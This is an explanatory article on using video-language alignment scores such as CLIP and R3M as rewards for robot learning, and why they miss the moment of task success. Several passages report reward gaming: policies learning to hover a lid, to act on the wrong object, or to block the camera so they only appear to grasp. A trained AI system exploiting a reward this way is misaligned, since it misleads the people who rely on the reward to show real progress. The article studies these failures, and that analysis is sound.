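# Video-language alignment scores as rewards for robot learning, and why they miss the moment of success

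## Reward functions, alignment scores and the moment of success

A video-language model is a neural network trained on videos paired with text. Given a clip and a sentence, it can return an alignment score, a number for how well the two match. Since the early 2020s, robotics researchers have used these scores as rewards. A person types an instruction such as "put the lid on the pot", a camera records the robot's attempt, the model scores the video against the instruction, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This approach is attractive because one pretrained model might replace the separate scoring programs that engineers otherwise write for each task.

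R3M, published in 2022, learned from first-person video with written descriptions, and one part of it scores how well the change between two images fits a sentence. RoboCLIP, from 2023, gives a single score to a whole attempt. *Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning* (Adeniji, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduced LAMP, a training method that takes its rewards from R3M's score. LAMP is often grouped with video-language models but is not one itself. In these systems and their successors, the score often picks out the right scene or the right kind of motion but barely differs between the instant a task succeeds and the instant before.

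### What a reward does

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. Time runs in discrete steps. At each step the policy, which is the program that chooses the robot's next action from what it observes, picks an action, and the arm moves. The reward function, a rule that gives the robot a number for its behaviour, then returns a reward $r_t$. Training changes the policy so as to raise the expected sum of these numbers over an attempt of $T$ steps:

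$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r_t\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The learning algorithm runs the current policy many times, records each attempt (called a rollout), and makes the actions that led to higher total rewards more probable. It gets information about the task's goal only through the reward $r_t$.

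Writing a good $r_t$ by hand is slow, as the history of one benchmark shows. *Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019) introduced a simulator with 50 manipulation tasks for a single robot arm, such as opening a drawer or inserting a peg. According to *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025), the developers began with one reward function, for picking up an object and placing it beyond a wall. It rewarded a fixed sequence: move the gripper above the object, open the gripper, lower it, close it once it is near enough to the object, raise it high enough to clear any wall, move it above the goal and lower it again. For the other tasks, they deleted the steps that did not apply. This worked reasonably well for some tasks, but for others no amount of optimisation produced a policy with a high success rate.

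The developers wrote 50 mostly new reward functions and kept adding geometric constraints to each one until a standard learning algorithm could master the task. After 20 million steps of practice, the algorithm reached roughly 90% success on at least 45 of the 50 tasks. When McLean and colleagues trained PaCo, a method for learning many tasks at once, on a set of ten tasks, its success rate was 26.2% with the old rewards and 73.6% with the new ones.

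All of these functions also use the exact coordinates of the gripper and the objects from the simulator, and a camera above a kitchen counter does not provide those coordinates.

One shortcut is a sparse reward, which checks only whether the task is done. *RLBench* (James, Ma and colleagues, 2019), a simulator with 100 household-style tasks, gives the robot +1 on completion and nothing before. Such a reward is easy to write, but an untrained policy can learn very little from it. The policy moves more or less at random and almost never puts a lid on anything, so nearly every rollout totals zero and the algorithm has no basis for ranking them. RLBench includes expert demonstrations of every task, and *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls them vital for getting past this problem. A dense reward avoids the problem by giving a number at every step,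 meant to show how well the attempt is going. An alignment score looks like a dense reward that needs neither coordinates nor a programmer.

### From a sentence to a number

The simplest case uses single images. CLIP is an image-text model that Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained on 400 million images with captions. It has two encoders. One turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other turns a sentence into a list of the same length. Write $\mathbf{v}$ for the embedding of the current camera image and $\mathbf{u}$ for the embedding of the instruction. Their cosine similarity is

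$$\cos(\mathbf{v},\mathbf{u})=\frac{\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{u}}{\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert}$$

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and the denominator multiplies their lengths. The result is the cosine of the angle between the lists, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25, or 0.96.

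In *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2024) used this quantity as the reward at each step. They did no further training on CLIP, which is what "zero-shot" means here. A simulated humanoid had to learn poses from sentences such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". It learned five of the eight poses with 100% success, among them kneeling, the splits and the lotus position. Hands on hips reached 64%, and arms crossed and standing on one leg stayed at 0%. Standing on one leg may be physically impossible for a simulated body with round feet. Rocamonde and colleagues conjectured that CLIP could not tell the two arm poses from ordinary standing.

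Model size mattered too. On the kneeling task, the largest public CLIP model gave 100% success and three smaller ones gave 0%, so some of these failures might go away with better models. But the experiment did not require precise timing. A human rater counted an attempt as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half of it, so a reward that rose several frames early or late would not have lowered the success rate.

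Why would a model that recognises the lotus position miss a pair of crossed arms? Part of the answer probably lies in how CLIP learns. Its training objective is a contrastive loss, which raises the score of matching pairs above the score of mismatched pairs. Take a batch of $N$ images with their captions, and let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity of image $i$ and caption $j$. There are $N$ true pairs and $N^2-N$ false ones. The loss is

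$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The left-hand fraction is the true caption's share of the total weight across all $N$ captions for image $i$, and the right-hand fraction is the true image's share across all $N$ images for caption $i$. The loss falls as both shares approach 1. The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly differences in similarity affect these shares. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) gives $\tau$ as 0.01 by the end of CLIP's training. At that value, raising a caption's cosine similarity by 0.02 multiplies its weight by $e^2$, or about seven.

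Adding the same amount to every $s_{ij}$ in the batch would not change the loss. Training therefore fixes the differences between scores but not their absolute level, so a similarity of 0.3 has no meaning of its own, such as "30% done". Only differences within a batch affect the loss. Most of the other captions in a batch are about unrelated things such as dogs, weddings and motorways, so a model can match a picture of a lid on a pot to its caption just by recognising the pot. The loss would push apart the caption's scores for a lid on the pot and a lid hovering over it only if the batch held both pictures, which must be rare in a random draw from the internet. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, accordingly describes such a score as a "semantic prior" and not a calibrated measure of progress, meaning how far an attempt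 has advanced towards completing its task.

Video-language models keep this general scheme, but the visual side can take several frames, and the training data can show actions instead of still scenes. Much of the data comes from two collections. *Ego4D* (Grauman, Westbury and colleagues, 2021) contains 3,670 hours of daily-life video from head-mounted cameras on 931 people, with timestamped sentences describing what the wearer does. *Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023) combines 60 existing datasets, with over a million real robot trajectories from 22 kinds of robot.

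### A lid, a pot and ten frames

Suppose a robot puts a lid on a pot and a camera records the attempt in ten frames. The gripper reaches for the lid, lifts it and carries it across the table. At frame 9 it holds the lid just above the pot. At frame 10 the lid rests on the rim, and this is the moment of success, the first frame at which the task's condition is met. If the robot had stopped at frame 9, the attempt would have been a near miss, meaning one that looks almost complete but does not meet the condition.

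A useful reward has to meet three requirements here: ordering, separation and timing. Ordering means that later frames of a good attempt score higher than earlier ones. Separation means that a success scores higher than a near miss. Timing means that the score changes at the right frame, which is frame 10, not frame 7. A score can meet some of these requirements and fail the rest, as the invented numbers below illustrate. The last column comes from a different attempt, in which the robot is still holding the lid above the pot when the recording ends.

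| What the score tracks | Frames 1 to 8 | Frame 9 (lid just above) | Frame 10 (lid resting) | Near miss, frame 10 (lid still held above) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0.1 rising to 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Lid close to pot | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Completion only (sparse reward) | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Progress, with a jump at success | 0.05 rising to 0.40 | 0.45 | 1.0 | 0.45 |

Value-order correlation, a common test of these models, is the rank correlation between a model's scores for the frames of a video and the frames' true order in time. A clock gets the maximum of 1 because it orders the frames perfectly, but it has no information about lids and fails separation completely. Zhang and colleagues point out more generally that such tests measure chronological consistency, and that a smooth, plausible curve can still be wrong if the model has not used the instruction.

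A score based on how close the lid is to the pot fails on separation and timing, but this may not be visible in the usual statistics. Rocamonde and colleagues judged their reward partly by its correlation with human labels of goal and non-goal images, which depends on the gap between the two groups' average scores. In the lid example, the non-goal group has nine frames, eight of them easy. The closeness score has a respectable-looking correlation of 0.67 with the correct labels, even though it gives frames 9 and 10 the same value.

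A score can also have good timing on a successful video without separating success from failure. Suppose the score jumps whenever the gripper opens. In the successful attempt, the gripper opens at frame 10, the moment of success. But it also opens in a failed attempt, when the robot lets go of a lid that is leaning crookedly against the handle. The sparse reward gets both separation and timing right, but it gives frames 1 to 9 the same zero, which brings back the problem that alignment scores were supposed to solve.

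Real models make the frame 9 mistake. In one case from *RoboReward* (2026), Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for reasoning about robots, gave 5 out of 5 to a video that ends with a toy monkey held above the towel it should be lying on.

### Why a small error becomes a large one

An occasional overrated near miss might be tolerable if people used these scores only to sort finished videos. It is a bigger problem in training, because training pushes the policy towards whatever the reward overrates.

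In the lid example, suppose a hovering lid scores 0.9, a resting lid 1.0, and a lid knocked onto the table 0.3, and that the robot stays in its final position for the rest of the attempt. If lowering the lid works with probability $p$, trying it earns an average of $p+0.3(1-p)$ per step, which exceeds 0.9 only when $p$ is above 6/7. A policy that succeeds less often than that earns more by hovering, so it gets less of the practice it needs to improve. If hovering scores 0.45 instead, the threshold drops to 3/14, or about 21%. Both rewards rank success highest, but the size of the gap between hovering and success determines whether the policy learns to finish. The problem is worse if success ends the attempt, because the robot then collects 1.0 once for finishing, or 0.9 at every remaining step for hovering.

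*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes something similar in an actual training run, which used a general vision-language model as the only source of reward for a nut-assembly task. The model produced many false positive rewards, meaning rewards for behaviour that has not done what the instruction says, and some of them came before the nut was in place. The predicted reward rose over training, but the policy never completed the task.

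A reward can teach the wrong behaviour even if it scores successes above failures and raises the success rate. In *CriticHack* (2026), a policy trained against a learned reward model to open a drawer improved by 10.2 percentage points, but it also learned to act on the wrong object more often. The paper's explanation is that training favours any outcome that scores above the outcomes it can replace. Suppose a robot has to put a lid on a particular pot, and a lid on the wrong pot scores 0.6 while a dropped lid scores 0.3. A policy that often drops lids will shift partly towards the wrong pot, whatever the right pot scores. Human judges can also reward the wrong behaviour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that learned to place its gripper between the camera and an object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

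Some of this is a problem of perception, which sharper models should help with, and the rest is a problem of specifying the goal. "Put the lid on the pot" leaves open whether the gripper must have let go, and whether a tilted lid counts. Rocamonde and colleagues warn that a reward will be misspecified whenever the sentence contains too little information about what the person intends, and they expect that risk to grow with harder tasks. Programmers who write success conditions by hand make the same choices explicitly. RLBench's task of taking a lid off a saucepan requires both that a simulated proximity sensor detect the lid and that the gripper be holding it. Meta-World typically counts a task as solved when the object is within a small distance of its goal, such as 5 centimetres, so a lid held 2 centimetres above its resting place would count as being on the pot.

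## How R3M scores video frames against a sentence

The videos used to train R3M are short clips, each paired with one sentence about what the person in it is doing, and they have no success conditions of this kind. *R3M* (Nair, Rajeswaran and colleagues, 2022) used these pairs to train an image encoder that other robotics projects could download and reuse. The score that later became a reward comes from a second network, which was trained alongside the encoder to improve it.

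### Training the image encoder

The clips come from Ego4D, the head-camera video collection described above. The encoder $\mathcal{F}$ is a ResNet, a standard type of image network. It takes a single frame $I$ and returns an embedding $z=\mathcal{F}(I)$. Each training step uses five frames from each of 16 clips: one from the first fifth of the clip, one from the last fifth, and three more at times $i<j<k$.

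A time-contrastive loss makes frames that are close in time close in the embedding space as well. For one clip it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{time}}=-\log\frac{e^{S(z_i,z_j)}}{e^{S(z_i,z_j)}+e^{S(z_i,z_k)}+e^{S(z_i,z')}}$$

Here $S$ is the negative of the straight-line distance between two embeddings, and $z'$ is the embedding of a frame from a different clip. This term does not use the sentence. If frame $i$ lies at distance 1 from frame $j$, 3 from frame $k$ and 5 from the other clip's frame, the loss is 0.14. Swapping the distances to $j$ and $k$ raises it to 2.14.

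Two small penalties keep the embeddings compact:

$$\lVert z\rVert_1=\sum_n |z_n|,\qquad \lVert z\rVert_2=\sqrt{\sum_n z_n^2}$$

The sum of absolute values, called the L1 norm, tends to push many entries towards zero. The reason for wanting this has to do with learning from few examples. A policy that copies a handful of demonstrations soon drifts into situations that none of them show, and Nair, Rajeswaran and colleagues expected it to cope better if it had fewer features to react to. The complete objective is

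$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{time}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{lang}}+10^{-5}\lVert z\rVert_1+10^{-5}\lVert z\rVert_2$$

The language loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{lang}}$ trains the encoder and the score predictor together.

### From LOReL's classifier to R3M's score

The score predictor, written $\mathcal{G}(z_0,z_t,l)$, takes three inputs: the embedding of the clip's first image, the embedding of a later image, and an embedding of the sentence $l$ from DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model. A five-layer network turns these into one number, meant to measure how much of the task described by the sentence was completed between the two images. The first image matters because many instructions describe a change, so an open drawer is evidence for "open the drawer" only if the drawer was closed at the start.

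This design comes from an earlier reward model called LOReL, which Nair, Mitchell and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation*, built for robots directly. (Suraj Nair is the first author of both papers.) They took 3,000 recorded episodes of a real robot at a desk, many of them clumsy or aimless, and paid online workers to describe each one as a command. LOReL is a classifier. Its output $R(s_0,s,l)$ is the estimated probability that going from the first image $s_0$ to the image $s$ completes the command $l$, and training minimises the cross-entropy

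$$-\mathbb{E}_{\text{pos}}\big[\log R(s_0,s,l)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{neg}}\big[\log\big(1-R(s_0,s,l)\big)\big]$$

Each positive example consists of an image from the start of an episode, one from the end, and that episode's description. Some negative examples pair a description with images from an episode that has a different description. Others keep the correct description but swap the two images, so that an opening drawer appears to close. The swapped images show the same objects, so the classifier cannot label them correctly just by recognising a drawer.

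On the real robot, a planner predicted the images that various action sequences would lead to and picked the sequence whose outcome LOReL scored highest. It completed 66% of trials across five instructions, but only 36% when the swapped examples were left out of training. Success at opening the left drawer fell from 90% to 30% and at moving a stapler from 50% to 0%, while success at reaching for a marker or a cabinet did not change. These numbers are rough, with ten trials per task, but the pattern makes sense because only the drawer and stapler tasks require an object to move. In simulation, with 50,000 episodes of one fixed scene, leaving out the swapped examples made almost no difference (56% against 55%).

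LOReL's labels are deliberately loose about timing. In the real-robot experiments, any image from the last quarter of an episode could serve as the completed state. In the ten-frame lid example, this rule would label frames 8, 9 and 10 as "lid on the pot". When Nair, Mitchell and colleagues used only the first and last images as positives, success fell to 32%. The looser rule gave them many more positive examples from each of the about 1,600 episodes left after filtering. Their tests would not have exposed the resulting timing errors, though. A drawer counted as open if it moved at least an inch at any point in the attempt, so the reward did not have to identify the right frame.

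Two images also don't show what happens between them. Nair, Mitchell and colleagues give "move in a circle slowly" as an instruction that LOReL cannot capture, and R3M's predictor has the same limitation.

### The language loss in numbers

R3M keeps LOReL's inputs but replaces the yes-or-no labels with comparisons. Take a clip with its sentence $l$. Let $s_{\text{later}}=\mathcal{G}(z_0,z_j,l)$ be the score for a later frame and $s_{\text{earlier}}=\mathcal{G}(z_0,z_i,l)$ the score for an earlier one, and let $s_{\text{other}}$ be the score when images from a different clip are paired with the same sentence. The language loss is

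$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{lang}}=-\log\frac{e^{s_{\text{later}}}}{e^{s_{\text{later}}}+e^{s_{\text{earlier}}}+e^{s_{\text{other}}}}$$

Suppose the later frame scores 2.0, the earlier frame 1.5 and the other clip 0. The three exponentials are 7.39, 4.48 and 1, so the later frame has 57% of the total weight and the loss is 0.555. If training lowers the earlier frame's score to 0, the later frame's share rises to 79% and the loss falls to 0.240.

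At the starting values, the earlier frame has 35% of the weight and the other clip has 8%. The gradient pushes each wrong candidate's score down in proportion to its weight, so it pushes more than four times as hard on the earlier frame as on the other clip. Once the predictor can distinguish scenes such as a kitchen and a garage, most of the remaining learning is therefore about getting the order right within a clip.

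For each clip, the actual training compares the frame from the last fifth with the first frame, frame $j$ with frame $i$, and frame $k$ with frame $j$. It also uses three other clips instead of one.

### No frame marks the end of the task

These comparisons do not identify the moment of success. In the lid example, the last fifth of the clip is frames 9 and 10, so the "final" image in training would show the lid hovering above the pot about half the time. The loss does not distinguish this image from one of the lid on the rim. R3M also compares the final image only with the clip's first frame and with other clips, never with a frame just before it.

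The comparisons among $i$, $j$ and $k$ seldom include both frames 9 and 10. Of the 120 ways to choose three frames from ten, 8 include both. A real clip usually has many more frames, so a pair that straddles the moment of success is even rarer. When such a pair is sampled, the loss requires the later frame to score higher, just as it does for frames 4 and 5.

The table below uses invented scores for the last three frames of the lid video to check what kind of curve the loss favours. In every row, frame 8 and images from other clips score 0, and frame 10 scores 2. Only the score for frame 9, where the lid is hovering, varies.

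| Shape of the curve | Score at frame 9 | Loss, frame 9 against 8 | Loss, frame 10 against 9 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump at success | 0.2 | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.62 |
| Even steps | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Hovering almost as good as done | 1.8 | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.48 |

The curve with a jump at success would make the best reward of the three, but it has the highest loss. The curve that gives the hovering lid nine tenths of the final score does as well as the even one. Comparing frame 10 with frame 8 gives the same loss in all three rows. R3M could still produce a jump, since a network could shrink all of these losses by widening the whole range of its scores. But within a given range, the loss gives the network no incentive to save a large step for the end.

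The earlier and later frames are paired with the same sentence, so a predictor could order them correctly while ignoring it, for example by measuring how much the picture has changed since the first image. Only the comparison with other clips makes the sentence necessary, and there, as with CLIP, recognising the pot may be enough. A predictor that added a score for whether the objects in the sentence are visible to a score for how much the picture has changed would have a low loss on most of the training data, but it would also give a high score to a robot that sweeps the lid off the table.

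### What Nair, Rajeswaran and colleagues tested

None of this was a problem for R3M's intended use. All the R3M experiments used the encoder without the score predictor, and the encoder was frozen, meaning it got no further training. The policy learned by imitation, not from rewards. It received the encoder's embedding of the camera image together with the robot's joint positions, and learned to output the action a demonstrator had taken in the same situation.

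The simulated tests covered 12 tasks: five from Meta-World, five in a kitchen, and two with a dexterous robot hand. Policies learned from 5 to 25 demonstrations per task, or 25 to 100 for the hand. Those using R3M succeeded in about 62% of attempts, more than 20 percentage points above policies that learned vision from scratch and more than 10 above those using CLIP or other existing encoders. R3M came first on 11 of the 12 tasks.

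The researchers then tested R3M on a Franka arm in a graduate student's apartment, using 20 demonstrations of each of five chores. Over ten trials per chore, the robot succeeded on average 56% of the time with R3M and 24% with CLIP's encoder. Success rates were similar for closing a drawer (80% with R3M and 70% with CLIP), but the robot put lettuce in a pan in 60% of trials with R3M and in none with CLIP.

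Training without the language loss lowered the simulated average from 62.4% to 53.2%, a larger drop than from leaving out the L1 penalty (59.4%). So learning to match clips with sentences made the encoder better at picking up what a policy needs to see. This is evidence about the embeddings, and it would hold even if the scores were too noisy to use. Neither the main text nor the appendix tests the score as a reward or as a detector of finished tasks. Nair, Rajeswaran and colleagues leave for future work whether the embeddings or the language module could supply a useful reward.

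### How R3M became a reward anyway

Other researchers took up that question within months, and they did so in two ways. One ignores the score predictor and replaces the sentence with a picture of the finished task. Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *VIP*, rewarded each step by how much closer it brought the camera image to this goal image in the embedding space:

$$r_t=\lVert z_t-z_{\text{goal}}\rVert_2-\lVert z_{t+1}-z_{\text{goal}}\rVert_2$$

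Ma and colleagues measured distance to the goal with R3M's encoder and with VIP, an encoder they trained on the same video collection to capture that distance. In recordings of a real robot, the distance went up instead of down on 32% of steps with R3M and on 24% with VIP. When they let a planner in the simulated kitchen consider more candidate action sequences, success with VIP rose to 44%, but success with R3M often fell, because a stronger planner finds more of the actions that the reward overrates.

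Tests on a real arm used the reward to decide which steps of about 20 demonstrations per task the policy should copy most closely. R3M's reward raised success at closing a drawer from 10% to 80% and at pushing a bottle into line from 50% to 70%. Success at placing a toy melon on a plate and folding a towel stayed at 0%, while VIP's reward reached 60% and 90% on those tasks. Yet as a frozen encoder for plain imitation, R3M scored slightly higher than VIP, with 55.9% against 53.6%. An encoder can evidently help a policy locate objects and still produce distances that make a poor reward.

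Distance to a goal image is a weak reward for the lid because frames 9 and 10 look nearly the same, and R3M's time-contrastive loss tends to give neighbouring frames similar embeddings. The robot will probably have received most of the reward for the attempt by the time the lid is hovering.

The other way is to use the score predictor itself, with a sentence. *Language-Driven Representation Learning for Robotics* (2023) plotted its scores frame by frame for videos of a person and a robot, with the sentence "opening the faucet". Both R3M's scores and CLIP's jumped from frame to frame and did not follow the progress of the action. This was a visual comparison on a few videos, in a paper that introduced a competing model, so it does not establish how often the score fails.

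*LIV* (2023) used the predictor to plan actions for five tasks in the simulated kitchen, such as opening a microwave. The planner tried out action sequences in the simulator and chose among them by the score of the last image. With R3M as downloaded, it succeeded in 8.8% of attempts, compared with 0% for CLIP. When the experimenters replaced each instruction with a random sentence, R3M's success rate was 12.1%. The increase is small enough to be noise, but the wrong sentences did not lower the success rate.

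*LIV* attributes this to the training objective. R3M's predictor learned to give higher scores to frames further apart in time, and such frames usually differ more, so it favours actions that change the picture. In this kitchen, changing the picture was sometimes enough, probably in part because each search started from a fixed motion that took the gripper close to the right object. In a Meta-World scene with a drawer, a tap and two mugs, where even random movements disturb the objects, R3M scored 18.3%, about the same as CLIP's 18.2%.

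The predictor's design does not seem to be the problem. After further training on videos of the kitchen tasks with R3M's objective, success rose to 16.1% with the correct sentence and fell to 0% with a random one. On the Meta-World tasks, the same training raised success to 43.9%, close to the 47.9% of a LOReL classifier. The predictor has to use the sentence to keep its loss low when the same few objects appear repeatedly in clips with different instructions.

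Adeniji and colleagues used the predictor for LAMP without any such further training, taking $\mathcal{G}(z_0,z_t,l)$ as the reward at every step $t$. They preferred its scores to those of other models because its training involves the order of frames.

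## How LAMP uses R3M's score to train a robot

LAMP trains a policy in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the robot practises with many objects and many sentences, and its reward combines R3M's score with a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. In the second, fine-tuning, the robot learns one task from a hand-written reward. Adeniji and colleagues left R3M's score out of this stage because of how it behaved on recordings of perfectly executed tasks.

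### Scores during perfect attempts

Adeniji and colleagues used R3M and two other models to score recorded expert episodes of RLBench tasks, step by step, against each task's instruction. The scores were very noisy and did not rise smoothly, even though the robot made no mistakes.

One of the other two models was ZeST, a way of scoring change with CLIP. A plain CLIP score for "open the microwave" depends largely on whether a microwave is in view, which is as true at the start of the attempt as at the end. Cui, Niekum and colleagues (2022), in *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?*, therefore subtracted the starting situation from both sides of the comparison. In LAMP's version the reward is

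$$r_t=(\mathbf{v}_t-\mathbf{v}_0)\cdot(\mathbf{u}-\mathbf{u}_0)$$

Here $\mathbf{v}_t$ and $\mathbf{v}_0$ are CLIP's embeddings of the current and first images, $\mathbf{u}$ is the embedding of the instruction, and $\mathbf{u}_0$ is the embedding of a sentence describing the opposite action, such as "close microwave".

In a simplified example, embeddings have only two entries, one for whether a microwave is in view and one for how far its door is open. "Open microwave" is (1, 1) and "close microwave" is (1, 0), so subtracting the second from the first cancels the microwave's presence and leaves (0, 1). If the door starts shut and is now half open, the images differ by (0, 0.5) and the reward is 0.5.

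Real embeddings are much less tidy. Cui and colleagues ranked images from recordings of a simulated kitchen by a similar score, based on cosine similarity, and checked how many of the top 25 showed the completed task. The share was 60.7% when the goal was given as a photograph from the internet, but only 9.8% when it was given as a sentence, slightly below the 11.4% expected from picking images at random. The scores were also sensitive to the robot's arm blocking the view, which is hard to avoid when the arm is handling something. In simulated table assembly, Cui and colleagues could not tell from the scores when the robot had reached each subgoal.

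The other model was InternVideo, which scores a whole clip. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *InternVideo*, started from CLIP and trained it further on millions of captioned videos and images. To get a reward at step $t$, Adeniji and colleagues gave it eight frames spread evenly over the attempt so far:

$$r_t=F\big(\big[s_{\lfloor t/8\rfloor},\,s_{\lfloor 2t/8\rfloor},\,\ldots,\,s_{\lfloor 8t/8\rfloor}\big]\big)\cdot\mathbf{u}$$

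The function $F$ is InternVideo's video encoder, $\mathbf{u}$ is now its embedding of the instruction, $s_k$ is the image at step $k$, and $\lfloor\ \rfloor$ means rounding down. Eight frames is a sensible number for recognising an action, since Wang and colleagues got their best results with four to eight when matching videos to captions without extra training, but it is awkward for timing. At frame 10 of the lid example, the clip consists of frames 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 10, so only one of the eight images shows the lid on the pot. At frame 9, the clip consisted of frames 1 to 7 and 9. Five of the eight positions differ between the two clips, four of them only because of rounding, so the score may change for reasons unrelated to the lid.

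A frozen model gives the same images and sentence the same score every time. Its errors therefore would not average out over many attempts, though the word "noisy" may suggest they would, and a policy can learn to seek out whatever scores too high.

Adeniji and colleagues judged that R3M's curves followed progress better than the other two, but they gave no number for this, such as a value-order correlation. The later workshop version leaves out the comparison and adds that the scores sometimes do not correspond well to the meaning of the task. They concluded that training on such a signal was unlikely to reach a stable solution. They based this prediction on the plot and, in the later version, cited the VIP and LIV papers in support. They did not test it by using the score as the only reward for one of these tasks and seeing whether the robot learned it.

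Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *MARVL*. They plotted rewards along a perfect attempt at Meta-World's task of pressing a button from above, and the rewards often swung or dropped even as the robot approached the goal. LIV and FuRL, two methods that adapt such models for use as rewards, gave negative values throughout. Part of the problem may be that CLIP is too sensitive to the camera's position. When Zhou and colleagues mapped its embeddings of images from five tasks and three viewpoints, the images grouped by viewpoint rather than by task.

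### The pretraining reward

The pretraining reward is a weighted sum of the novelty bonus and R3M's score, $r_t^{\text{LAMP}}=\mathcal{G}(z_0,z_t,l)$:

$$r_t^{\text{pre}}=\alpha\,r_t^{\text{novel}}+(1-\alpha)\,r_t^{\text{LAMP}},\qquad \alpha=0.9$$

The bonus comes from Plan2Explore, a method that *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020) introduced for exploring without any task reward. The robot learns a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action. A group of smaller models, ten of them in LAMP, learns alongside it to predict the next state in the world model's internal description. The bonus is their disagreement. Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues (2025), in *SENSEI*, write it as

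$$r_t^{\text{novel}}=\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\operatorname{Var}_n\!\big(\hat z^{\,n}_{j,t}\big)$$

where $\hat z^{\,n}_{j,t}$ is model $n$'s prediction for entry $j$ of the description, and $J$ is the number of entries. If three models predict 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for an entry, the variance is 0.06. If all three predict 0.5, it is zero. Models that have had plenty of practice with a situation make nearly the same prediction, so the bonus fades as the situation becomes familiar.

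Novelty's share of the reward depends on the typical size of each term as well as the weights, so a weight of 0.9 does not mean that novelty supplies 90%. This share also changes during training, because disagreement shrinks while R3M's score doesn't have to. Once waving its arm is no longer novel, a robot gets little more reward for it, and R3M's score has more influence on what it tries next.

### One episode of practice

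Adeniji and colleagues built the practice environment from RLBench's simulator. They used 96 randomised environments, pasting images from Ego4D over the table, walls and floor but keeping RLBench's ordinary textures with a probability of 0.2. The objects came from ShapeNet, a library of 3D models. In their released code, each scene has three objects drawn from 11 classes, including mugs, laptops, taps and telephones.

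They asked ChatGPT for sentence templates and for synonyms of the objects' names. Some templates are commands ("move the mug") and others describe a finished action ("the mug is moved"). Some mention a hand and others a robot arm, since R3M had learned from videos of people. Each episode then goes as follows:

1. The program randomises the textures and objects, picks a template such as "Pick up the [NOUN]", and fills the gap with a synonym for one of the objects.
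2. The policy controls the robot for the episode, using the camera images and an embedding of the sentence.
3. The frozen R3M model scores every frame against the sentence.
4. The program stores the episode with its scores, draws a batch of stored experience, adds the novelty bonus and updates the world model and the policy.

The policy takes the sentence as an input, so it can learn different behaviour for "lift the mug" and "lift the telephone". A new sentence also gives a new reward without anyone having to program it. Adeniji and colleagues considered this the main attraction of alignment scores for pretraining. They also hoped varied sentences would make it harder for the policy to exploit errors in the score for any one sentence.

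### Fine-tuning on a hand-written reward

For the second stage, Adeniji and colleagues chose an instruction that roughly described the new task and kept it fixed. They replaced the pretraining reward with a dense reward computed from the simulator's exact state. The released code sets the novelty weight to zero in this stage. They continued to train the whole network except for the critic, which estimates future reward. There, they retrained only a final linear layer to keep training stable.

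So someone still has to write a reward function, but LAMP is meant to reduce how much the robot has to practise with it. LAMP also doesn't depend on whether R3M can recognise the moment of success, because in the second stage a program with access to the simulator's state measures progress on the task.

The test tasks came from RLBench and were absent from pretraining. They included picking up a cup, taking the lid off a saucepan, pushing a button, closing a microwave and turning a tap. LAMP learned consistently better than a policy trained from scratch. Compared with pretraining on Plan2Explore's novelty bonus alone, it did better on some tasks and about equally well on others. Adeniji and colleagues also tried random network distillation, another novelty method, which beat Plan2Explore on the saucepan task but did worse than LAMP.

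The LAMP paper attributes the benefit to R3M's score steering the robot towards interactions that are meaningful to people, and away from behaviour that is new but not useful. The paper also suggests that the benefit could instead come from practising with many different rewards of any kind, which would produce a network that adapts quickly to a new one.

Adeniji and colleagues ran each method only three times, with different random starting conditions, so a modest gap between two learning curves could easily be luck. They also fixed the gripper's orientation, so the policy controlled only the gripper's movement in three directions and its opening. This excluded tasks such as pouring, which require the gripper to tilt. They used a learning algorithm called Masked World Models because three more standard ones could not reliably solve all the test tasks, even with these restrictions and hand-written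 rewards.

### Instructions against lines from *Hamlet*

If the score helps because of what the sentences mean, unsuitable sentences should help less. Adeniji and colleagues pretrained policies with six styles of sentence and fine-tuned each policy on picking up a cup. The first style was always "Pick up the [NOUN]". The next four combined relevant or irrelevant verbs with correct or random nouns. The sixth was snippets from the opening of *Hamlet*, such as "Tush, tush, 'twill not appear."

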